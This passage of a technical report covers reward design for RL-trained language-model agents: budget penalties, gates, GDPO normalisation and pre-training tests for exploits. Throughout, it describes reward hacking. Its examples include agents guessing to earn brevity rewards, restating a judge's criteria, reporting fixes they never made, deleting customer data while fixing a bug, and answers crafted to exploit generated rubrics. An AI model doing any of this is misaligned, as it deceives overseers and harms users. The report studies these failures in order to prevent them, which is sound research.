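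Averages can also hide violations when budgets differ. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, note that a policy can overspend on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Two of their rewards therefore limit how often runs exceed the budget, rather than average spending, and keep a separate multiplier for each budget. These limits still apply to groups of runs, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget also needs a cutoff that stops the run.

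In the simulated control tasks in *Learning When to Act* (2026), blocking unsafe actions worked much better than penalising them. A program that overrode unsafe actions had no violations by construction. A penalty multiplier with a 1% limit left violation rates of 8% for a pendulum and 35% for a small drone, even for the best saved policies. By the end of training, the rates had risen to 43% and 59%, and the pendulum's rate varied very widely between seeds.

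### Limits on tokens and tool calls

The same methods can limit resources, which are easier to measure than harm. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, published in February, trained small reasoning models to answer maths questions within an average token budget. Their first cost was proportional to length minus the budget. It paid the model for shortening answers that already met the budget, and answers became extremely short. They replaced it with a cost that is 0 up to the budget B and then grows with the length L:

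cost = max((L − B) ÷ B, 0)

They also cap the multiplier so that a correct answer never scores below a wrong answer that stays within the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the longest answer has a cost of 1, so the cap is 1.

The table shows average results on four maths benchmarks.

| Model | Version | Correct answers (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
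| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Original | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| | LACONIC | 50.3 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | Original | 46.7 | 9,940 |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 44.5 | 4,892 |
| | LACONIC | 44.6 | 2,914 |

LACONIC cut response length by 52% and 71%, while accuracy fell by 0.8 and 2.1 points. Ordinary GRPO, which had no length penalty, lost at least as much accuracy, so the length limit probably caused little of the loss. But on the harder questions of AIME 2024, the DeepScaleR model averaged 3,976 tokens, nearly twice its training budget of 2,000.

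An agent has to spread its budget over many turns. Lamb and colleagues trained 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on a simple grid-based game and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, tool calls or turns, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget after every turn. The researchers compared several ways of scoring runs that overspend. For five of these methods, the table shows the reward for each of four possible results and how far the method trailed the best one, on average, in the share of tasks solved within budget.

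| Reward | Solved within budget | Solved at 1.5 times the budget | Failed within budget | Failed at 1.5 times the budget | Gap to best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Dual, at its highest price | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.9 |

Dual combines the Linear-Mag penalty with a learned penalty for going over budget at all, so runs can still get different scores when every run in a group is over budget. Linear-Mag probably did worst because a solution at 1.5 times the budget keeps three quarters of its reward. Gate-Neg generally produced the most runs within budget, but it solved fewer tasks. It ranks a failure within budget above a success slightly over it, so an agent near the limit gets a better score by giving up.

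Agents trained with the stronger rewards solved more tasks within budget than agents trained on task success alone, but the rewards didn't make them better at the tasks in general. When Lamb and colleagues counted solutions regardless of budget, agents that spent more usually solved more. Most comparisons used a single random seed, so the small gaps between Dual, Gate and Sigmoid-Gate may be due to chance.

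Stopping training runs at the budget worked less well than Gate, which lets them continue past it and gives them 0. The gap was 7.6 points with stopping and 3.3 with Gate. A stopped run contains no actions beyond the limit, so the training update has no overspending to discourage. This suggests using the cutoff after deployment but not during training.

OTC-PO, a third approach, multiplies the score for correctness by a score for efficiency. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) reports up to 68.3% fewer tool calls and up to 215.4% higher tool productivity, at comparable accuracy. The productivity figure adds little, because making 68.3% fewer calls for the same number of correct answers raises correct answers per call by about 215%.

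Multiplication has an advantage over subtraction because a wrong answer scores 0 however few calls it took, so an agent gains no reward by giving up early. But OTC-PO's standard of efficiency isn't fixed. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), the standard is the fewest calls among the correct runs in the same group, which drifts as the policy changes. If one run answers correctly from memory, every run that looked for evidence appears wasteful. The reward may therefore teach the agent to guess, which the context term should discourage.

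Other papers report that OTC has mixed effects on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowers the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by 14.2% in one case, but *AdaTIR* allowed the methods it compared different numbers of calls. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks while calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per question.

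A fixed reference would remove the drift. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only the tool calls beyond the number in a reference solution plus some slack. On questions that need no tools, the agent earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. The method requires a reference solution for every task, and it may penalise an unusual but valid route that needs more calls than the reference.

### Choosing between a penalty, a multiplier and a gate

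A fixed penalty suits a specific act that a program can recognise and that the agent often commits, because every group of runs then contains some that did it and some that didn't. The agent will still commit the act if success is worth more than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.3, a run that deletes the customer data and fixes the bug still earns 0.7, while a run that leaves the data alone and fails to fix the bug earns 0. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, rejects fixed weights partly for this reason. But a very large penalty makes inaction more attractive, especially early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

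An adaptive multiplier suits quantities that are acceptable up to a point, such as tokens or unnecessary refusals. In a single-seed comparison by Han, a fixed multiplier of 2 reduced harmful help from 13.3% to 9.7%, while an adaptive one with corrected estimates reduced it to 7.1%. The adaptive multiplier ended at 2.1, close to the fixed value. The correction may explain part of the difference in harmful help.

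The policy can meet a limit on harm by refusing more requests, so Han also limited refusals. Refusals of harmless requests still rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a test set of 100, but stayed at or below 2% on a larger set. A multiplier also stops pushing the average down once it reaches the limit, so the policy can keep breaking the rule at the permitted rate.

The ceiling on the multiplier should depend on what the cost measures. For tokens, it makes sense to set a ceiling that keeps every success above every failure, since a correct answer that runs long is still useful. But a repair that deletes customer data should score below an honest failure.

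A gate that cancels the whole reward scores the harmful repair the same as the honest failure, and a gate that makes the reward negative scores it lower. Gates suit rules that no success can excuse, provided the check rarely makes mistakes, because a single false alarm wipes out the reward for a good run. The agent can respond by stopping well before the limit, as with Gate-Neg. Once a run has broken the rule, more harm doesn't lower its reward any further. Overruns under both gates were still comparatively small in Lamb and colleagues' budget experiments, but the same may not be true of other kinds of harm.

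A developer can also use the rule engine to block acts that must never happen. Li and Shi's engine needs only the current state and the proposed action, so the same program could block a deletion while training still penalises the attempt.

All of these methods let the agent shift resource use or harm to somewhere the check doesn't cover. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, a limit on turns led the agents to make more tool calls per turn, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The instructions had suggested this, so it was a legitimate way to save turns. But in the grid game, an agent that packs several moves into one turn acts without seeing the results in between. Rules about commands have a similar gap. If the engine looks for a deletion command, an agent can write a script that empties the same files, and the engine detects only that a program has started. Comparing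 the protected data before and after each action would catch both the command and the script.

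## Combining the scores into one training signal

Before the four scores can change the policy, training usually has to turn them into one advantage per run. Whether a penalty is large enough therefore depends on what the other parts are worth. Suppose four runs at the export bug receive these scores:

| Run | What the agent did | Outcome | Process | Context | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
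| A | Fixed the bug clumsily | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Fixed the bug but deleted customer data | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | Investigated carefully but fixed nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | Worked badly and fixed nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

### Three formulas for the same four runs

The usual approach is a weighted sum, such as:

R = outcome + 0.5 × process + 0.5 × context − 0.5 × violation

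The rewards are 1.35, 1.10, 0.90 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.90. The table shows the advantages under this formula and two others. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scales all four advantages by the same factor and doesn't change their signs.

| Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.5, penalty of 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.65 |
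| Weights of 0.5, penalty of 1 | +0.575 | −0.175 | +0.125 | −0.525 |
| Weights of 0.2, any violating run scores 0 | +0.74 | −0.40 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The first formula reinforces run B, which deleted customer data. A penalty of 1 makes B's advantage negative, but it also lowers the mean to 0.775. Run C, which fixed nothing, is now above average, so the update reinforces it.

The third formula reinforces only run A, and both of its changes, the gate and the lower weights, are necessary. With the gate but weights of 0.5, the update would also reinforce C, whose advantage would be +0.275. With weights of 0.2 and a penalty of 1 instead of the gate, the update would discourage D (−0.36) more than B (−0.22), although D broke no rule.

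### What a sum throws away

Under the first formula, run C scores 0.90. A run that fixed the bug, scored 0.4 for both process and context, and broke a rule would also score 0.90 (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5). GRPO would give both runs the same advantage, although run C needs to finish the job and the other needs to stop breaking rules. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, a paper on training models to describe images, that when training normalises the sum of any continuous scores, a run's scores affect its advantage only through their total.

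Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a January paper from the chip company Nvidia, give an example with two runs and two pass-or-fail parts. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so meeting both criteria earns no stronger an update than meeting one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in this report's other examples.)

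A sum also lets the part with the widest spread dominate. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues measured this effect in *Two is better than one* (May 2026), while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems without reference answers. One part of the reward scored how well an answer agreed with the model's other answers, from 0 to 1. The other scored how confident the model was in the words it generated, on a much wider scale. When they added the parts before normalising, the confidence score's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement score's throughout training.

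Normalising the parts separately made the two gradients similar in size. After 280 training steps, the model solved 67.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 46.5% when the parts were added before normalising. Neither part checked correctness, so the experiment shows that one part can dominate another, but it doesn't test the case where the weaker part is a verifier.

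*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) points out that parts of the reward can cancel each other when they move in opposite directions, as when tidy runs tend to fail. The spread of the sum then shrinks, and dividing by a tiny spread turns small random differences into large updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general version of this for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards.

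### GDPO: normalising each part first

Li and Shi's penalties and Han's safety limits already relied on normalising two signals separately. GDPO applies the idea to any number of parts:

part's advantage = (run's score on the part − group's mean) ÷ group's standard deviation

total = w₁ × first part's advantage + w₂ × second part's advantage + …

final advantage = (total − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation

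The batch contains the runs of every task in the update. This last step keeps the advantages at a stable size regardless of the number of parts, and training sometimes failed to converge without it.

In the two-run example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. But GDPO doesn't recover every difference that GRPO loses. In another example, three runs score 1, 1, 0 on one part and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so the model learns nothing under GRPO. With equal weights it learns nothing under GDPO either, because the two parts' normalised scores are opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages.

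In the first experiment, small models learned to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Simply removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation left none of the answers in the correct format.

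The second experiment rewarded maths answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. The table gives the results on AIME competition problems, in percent.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
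| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Over the limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every trained model solved fewer of these problems than it had before training. Under both methods, the models learned within about 100 steps to keep their answers short, and correctness fell while they did so. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped. With that change, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 57.7%, more than before training, with 12.3% of its answers over the limit. The same model trained with GRPO solved 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit.

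### What separate normalisation does to the four runs

GDPO makes every part vary by the same amount, including parts the designer considers minor. The table shows the normalised scores for the export bug, with the violation counted as a penalty, and the totals before the batch step.

| Run | Outcome | Process | Context | Violation | Total, all weights 1 | Total, weights of 0.5 except for outcome |
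|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −0.93 | −0.35 | +0.58 | +0.30 | +0.65 |
| B | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.12 | −1.73 | −0.19 | +0.40 |
| C | −1.00 | +1.44 | +1.50 | +0.58 | +2.52 | +0.76 |
| D | −1.00 | −0.93 | −1.27 | +0.58 | −2.63 | −1.81 |

Under both sets of weights, the tidy failure gets the strongest reinforcement. Cutting the process and context weights to 0.2 while keeping the penalty weight at 1 gives advantages of +1.32, −0.62, +0.17 and −0.86, which still reinforces C slightly. This is partly due to the penalty, since B's violation gives every other run a credit of 0.58. B and C both get negative advantages only if the penalty weight is between about 0.64 and 0.71, and that range would differ for another group of runs. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregivers, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised parts.

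The effect is worse when a part hardly varies. If the four context scores were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, the difference of 0.02 would give run C a normalised score of +1.73, more than the +1 that A and B get for fixing the bug. Chen and colleagues note that adding a small constant to the denominator stabilises a part that barely varies, but it helps only when the scores are practically identical.

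*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, October 2026) makes the same point with groups of eight runs. If all eight answers are correct and one scores 0.01 lower than the others on a minor part, that answer gets −2.47. If four answers are correct and four wrong, and only the correct ones earn the minor part, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

They trained three models on a mixture of maths, code, instruction-following and writing, with a length reward for every task. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, GDPO scored 54.3, 58.4 and 53.9, compared with 54.7, 57.9 and 55.3 for ordinary GRPO, so GDPO's advantage in Nvidia's experiments doesn't seem to be general. Setting the weight of the length rewards and an additional writing reward to 0 raised maths scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four. A weight of 0.5 recovered much less of the maths gain.

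Their own method, CONCUR, adjusts each minor part's normalised scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. A run with a better outcome can't get a lower minor score than one with a worse outcome, and runs with a perfect outcome all get the same minor score. CONCUR scored 58.7, 64.0 and 59.1, above both GDPO and training without the minor parts.

The gain would probably be smaller for the export bug. When the outcome is pass or fail, the second condition removes all differences between successful runs. The method also assumes that a failed run scores no higher on a minor part than its outcome score of 0. The process and context terms would then only strengthen the outcome signal, without adding information.

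### How much the lesser parts may weigh

A sensible rule is that no mix of lesser parts may outweigh success. Suppose the process and context scores run from 0 to 1 and have weights p and c. The worst run that fixes the bug without a violation scores 1, and the best failure scores p + c. Every clean success therefore beats every failure only if:

p + c < 1

Weights of 0.5 don't meet this limit, because a perfectly tidy failure ties with a clumsy fix.

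The limit determines how the runs rank, but not which ones the update reinforces. A failure can rank below the only success and still be reinforced because it scores above average. Suppose a group of n runs contains one success that scores 1, one failure that scores w = p + c, and n − 2 failures that score 0. The mean is (1 + w) ÷ n, so the better failure stays below it only if w < 1 ÷ (n − 1). This threshold is 0.33 for four runs and 0.14 for eight. Weights of 0.2 each give w = 0.4, which exceeds both. Run C avoided reinforcement partly because its scores weren't perfect.

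Smaller weights do little harm with a summed reward, because GRPO cancels them in groups where every run fails. GDPO doesn't cancel them, so a small weight also weakens the signal in those groups.

GDPO needs its own limit on p and c. After normalisation, a success and a failure differ by at least 2 on a pass-or-fail outcome, but two runs can differ by up to √(2n) on any other part. To keep every clean success ahead of every failure, p + c must be less than √(2 ÷ n), which is about 0.71 for four runs, 0.5 for eight and 0.25 for 32.

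A rule violation needs a much larger weight than steps or context use. In a summed reward, a rule-breaking success scores below every clean failure only if the penalty exceeds 1 + p + c, where p and c are the weights on steps and context use. With both weights at 0.2, the penalty must exceed 1.4. A gate that sets the reward to 0 after a violation ranks outcomes almost the same way without this calculation.

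*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) applied the weight limit to coding agents. The model being trained compared pairs of its own runs that had the same test result, using the correct patch as a reference. These comparisons raised or lowered the reward by up to a₁ for successful runs and up to a₀ for failed runs, with a₀ + a₁ < 1. Adjusting only the failed runs, by up to 0.15, worked about as well as adjusting both and needed fewer comparisons.

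On SWE-bench Verified, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 32.1% with test results alone to 34.7%, and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 34.4% to 35.5%. The second gain is within the variation between repeated evaluations. Random adjustments in the same range didn't reproduce the gains, so the comparisons probably helped.

Checking a formula at its extremes can reveal flaws. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, scores nine criteria and treats five as primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. As printed, the rule gives 7 to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria, but only 5 to an idea that meets all five primary criteria.

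### Adding, multiplying, gating and capping

Adding the scores together is especially risky when the agent can earn one of the less important ones without doing the task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

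| How the rewards were combined | Solved (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 21.3 | 9 |
| The lower of the two | 21.9 | 9 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 22.2 | 9 |
| Each part normalised separately | 21.7 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1 | 175 |

The model learned to write a bare guess under five of the seven rewards. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. A short guess earns the brevity reward every time, while a serious attempt earns the correctness reward only sometimes, so equal credit favours guessing. Guessing took over in the calculation even though the policy initially made serious attempts 45% of the time and guessed only 5% of the time.

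A small weight doesn't reliably prevent this, because GRPO cancels the weight whenever every attempt is wrong. In another test, Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of problems. With a weight of 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model was unharmed, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved only 4.0% of the problems. They chose these rewards because they are easy to exploit, so a well-made process score should do less damage.

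Li and colleagues' gate gives 1 to a correct short answer, 0.5 to a correct long one and 0 to any wrong one. Multiplying the outcome by (1 + bonus) does the same job when the outcome is 0 or 1, since every failure still gets 0. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes this equivalence and compares the two methods when the outcome is a graded score. Multiplying worked as a soft gate, while gates with a fixed threshold scored worse and made the answers too short.

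*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a soft gate for search agents, where F measures how well the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1:

R = F + F × sigmoid(F) × (grounding + cost + redundancy + action penalty)

The multiplier F × sigmoid(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, about 0.31 for F = 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a wrong answer earns no credit for good citations. But the formula also applies this gate to penalties, so a wrong answer isn't penalized either. In the export bug example, an agent that deleted the customer data and fixed nothing would receive no penalty. A violation penalty therefore has to stay outside any gate that depends on success.

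All these gates have a serious drawback for long tasks. When every run fails, they set every lesser part to 0, and the group produces no update. Capping keeps the partial credit but limits its size. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, published in October, added a cap after auditing 4,352 runs by command-line agents. Their earlier reward grew with the number of checks passed, without an upper limit. Failed runs had received 50.09% of all the reward, and 158 of them had scored at least 1. The new reward is:

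R = S + P ÷ (P + D)

S is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for each type of task. If D is 40, passing 40 checks earns 0.5 and passing 360 earns 0.9. Partial credit never reaches 1, so every failure scores below every success. Rescoring the same runs cut the failures' share to 28.72%. This shows how the new reward scores old behaviour, but it doesn't separate the reward's effect on training from the effects of the other changes Yang and colleagues made. The gap between a failure and a success can also be small, because a failure that passes many checks may score 0.95 and a success that passes few may score 1.1.

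*ProCredit* (2026) avoids the weight limit by using a progress score that reaches its maximum only when the agent succeeds. If progress starts at Φ₀ and has weight k, a success earns 1 + k(1 − Φ₀) and a failure at most k(1 − Φ₀), so a success scores at least 1 more than a failure for any k. However, on tasks that no policy can always complete, training may still favor a policy that makes more partial progress but succeeds less often. When k is large, a lead of 1 is also small compared with the score differences between failures.

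These methods can be combined. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, multiplies a capped bonus for tool calls by the accuracy score, subtracts penalties for malformed or repetitive runs, and then restricts the total to a fixed range. Unlike the search-agent formula above, it does not multiply the penalties by accuracy, so they still apply to failed runs.

### Whether another part is worth adding

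*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argued that every added part gives the policy something new to exploit, and the maths experiments support this. The brevity reward had a reasonable purpose, yet it cut the share of problems solved by two thirds. When Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the model still exploited both extra rewards, even with Rubric Dropout.

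But a designer who keeps only the final result can't tell one failure from another. Such distinctions produced the gains in Wu and colleagues' experiment, though the gains were only one to three percentage points.

The choice depends mainly on how easily an agent can earn that part of the reward without making progress. Short answers, frequent tool calls and neat citations are easy to produce in a run that achieves nothing, so they should count only when the run passes the gate. Verified progress, such as reproducing the export bug, is harder to fake, so it can earn a small, capped credit even in failed runs. A process score from a model judge falls in between, so its weight should shrink during training, as in the video-editing experiment.

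## Testing the reward for exploits before training

Gates, caps and weight limits keep a failed run from outscoring a successful one, but they don't determine how failed runs rank against each other. When every run in a group fails, GRPO trains on the score differences between them. A designer can check those differences before training by scoring some deliberately bad runs.

### Bad runs that should lose

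1. Collect two honest runs of the same task, one that succeeds and one that fails after sensible work. The untrained model can usually supply the failure.
2. Write the bad runs by hand, or tell a model to produce them.
3. Score every run with the complete reward, using the judge, prompts and weights that training will use. If a model judge takes part, score each run several times, because a single verdict may be luck.
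4. If a bad run beats the honest failure, repair the part of the reward that let it through. Then score all the runs again, since a repair can open a gap elsewhere.

Suppose the reward for the export bug is the outcome plus 0.2 times a process score and 0.2 times a context score. A judge sets the process score after reading the agent's steps and closing message. The context score is the share of three relevant passages that the agent cites. None of the runs in the table fixes the bug, so the outcome is always 0.

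| Run | Process | Context | Reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that reproduces the bug, but whose fix fails | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | |
| Stops at once with an empty patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | None needed |
| Runs the existing tests 30 times and changes nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | None needed |
| Cites every line of the bug report and every file | 0.3 | 1 | 0.26 | Count precision as well as recall |
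| Restates the judge's criteria as claims about its patch | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Judge the patch and the logs, not the message |
| Reports a complete fix without editing a file | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.29 | Compare claims with a log of the agent's actions |

Three of the five bad runs scored higher than the honest attempt. If those three and the honest attempt formed a group, the false report would get an advantage of +1.57 and the honest attempt would get −1.12.

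The other two bad runs lose only because of details in the formula. If the reward added up the step scores instead of averaging them, running the tests 30 times would earn 0.2 × 30 × 0.8 = 4.8, far more than fixing the bug. If the honest attempt had lost 0.5 for breaking a rule, its reward would be −0.27 and stopping immediately would score higher, which is the inaction trap. The list should also include a run that fixes the bug but breaks a serious rule, to compare with an honest failure that breaks none.

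### GRACE-DS: telling agents to chase the reward

Handwritten runs cover only the exploits that the designer thought of. Another approach is to tell capable agents to maximise the reward and see what they do. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, first published in June, did this with agents that build prediction models from tables of data, for example to predict which customers will leave a bank. The reward is:

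weighted score = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code

penalty = the smaller of the total penalties and 0.6 × weighted score

reward = the larger of (weighted score − penalty) and a small floor

Performance measures how good the predictions are, planning measures what the agent's plan covers, and code is the average of many automatic checks, such as whether the work is reproducible. The floor is between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on how far the agent got. Four critical errors set the reward for a step to 0 despite the floor: letting the answers leak into the model's inputs, training on the validation data, reaching private data, and tampering with protected data.

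Suppose a run scores 0.8 for performance, 1 for planning and 0.9 for code. Its weighted score is 0.44 + 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.86. If its penalties total 0.7, the cap reduces them to 0.52 and the reward is 0.34. A critical error would make the reward 0. With the cap, an honest but untidy run keeps at least 40% of its score, so the agent has less reason to avoid penalties by doing nothing.

The checklist would reveal a weakness in the formula. With no penalties, a useless prediction model with perfect planning and code earns 0.45, while a model that scores 0.8 on performance and zero on everything else earns 0.44. To help prevent this, Tsymbalov and colleagues give the agent only vague hints about unmet checks. An agent that knew the details could get credit for inspecting the data by running the one-line command that counts missing values, then ignore the count.

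Eight language models attempted ten tasks. The table shows how three instructions changed the reward and the quality of the predictions on a hidden test. On the quality scale, a trivial baseline scores 0 and a reference model scores 1.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs | Change in reward | Change in hidden-test quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward, with the criteria hidden | 480 | +0.003 | −0.050 |
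| Maximise the reward, given the names of the criteria | 480 | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Treat the reward as the only goal and don't solve the task | 120 | −0.027 | −0.083 |

Agents that tried to maximize the reward barely raised it, and their predictions got worse. They had little to gain on planning and code, where ordinary runs already averaged 0.136 out of 0.15 and 0.275 out of 0.30. The adversary in the last row was also weaker than its instructions imply. Agents told not to solve the task still averaged 0.664 for quality, compared with 0.747 for ordinary agents, so they mostly solved it anyway.

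Within a task, a run's final reward was only weakly related to its hidden-test quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.296. Tsymbalov and colleagues also correlated quality with each part of the reward that agents received while working. The correlation was 0.239 for performance, 0.121 for planning and 0.050 for code. The code part carried 30% of the weight, but its correlation was too small to distinguish from zero.

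This experiment tests only prompted agents, and training optimizes the reward much more strongly. A prompted agent has at most eight actions in which to learn what raises its score, whereas a model in training can gradually discover the checks that the prompt hides over thousands of runs. A gain of 0.014 also matters more in training, because GRPO enlarges small differences when scores otherwise tie. Tsymbalov and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall quality across 15 sets of weights, but they changed only the feedback that the agents saw and trained no model on the weights. The result may therefore not hold in training.

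### ImpossibleRubrics: attacking a generated rubric

When a language model writes the rubric, the designer may never read most of the criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tests such rubrics on 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task includes a set of documents, a question that demands a firmer conclusion than the documents support, and a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim.

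In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Claude Opus 5 checks the first of these answers against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if that answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

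In one question, the task is to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that a lack of trials means there is no chance of prevention. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer explained that the documents support no figure and scored 36.

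Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion can show the attacker which false claim to make. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed, but the final check used the same certificates, so the test design partly guaranteed this result.

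Adding one general sentence to the prompt, asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. For the same 45 attacks, with the same rubrics and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better for comparing rubrics under one checker than for estimating how many rubrics are unsafe. Results also vary between rubrics by the same author. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some of the six failed while others held. Developers should test the exact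 rubrics they will use in training.

Qin and colleagues also ran a test without an attacker. Claude Sonnet answered 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric, and they used the rubric to pick the best answer to each. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. On the other 13, the chosen answer was always honest. A rubric that fails against a deliberate attack can therefore still be useful for choosing among ordinary answers. Training falls between these two cases, because the policy never reads the rubric but gets thousands of attempts to score well on it.

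For an agent, the equivalent would be an export bug that it can't fix, perhaps because a file is missing. The checklist should compare an honest report of the problem with a false fix presented confidently.

### RubricArmor: repairing the rubric first

Finding a bad answer that scores well also shows how to improve the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October, automate this for each task:

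1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The grading model scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
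5. The method keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only for Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a criterion for the location.

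Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often the better of two answers scored higher. Averaged over nine test sets, this happened 70.11% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote in one go, 73.97% with the best rival method and 77.09% with RubricArmor. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.69% when the attacker described a possible fault without writing the answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric without a deliberate fault. This is a good argument for scoring actual bad runs instead of just thinking about how a reward might fail.

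They then trained three small models on the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it never led the next-best method by more than 1.6 points. They didn't directly measure hacking during training, but the lead held when the benchmarks corrected for length and style, which suggests the models weren't winning by writing longer answers.

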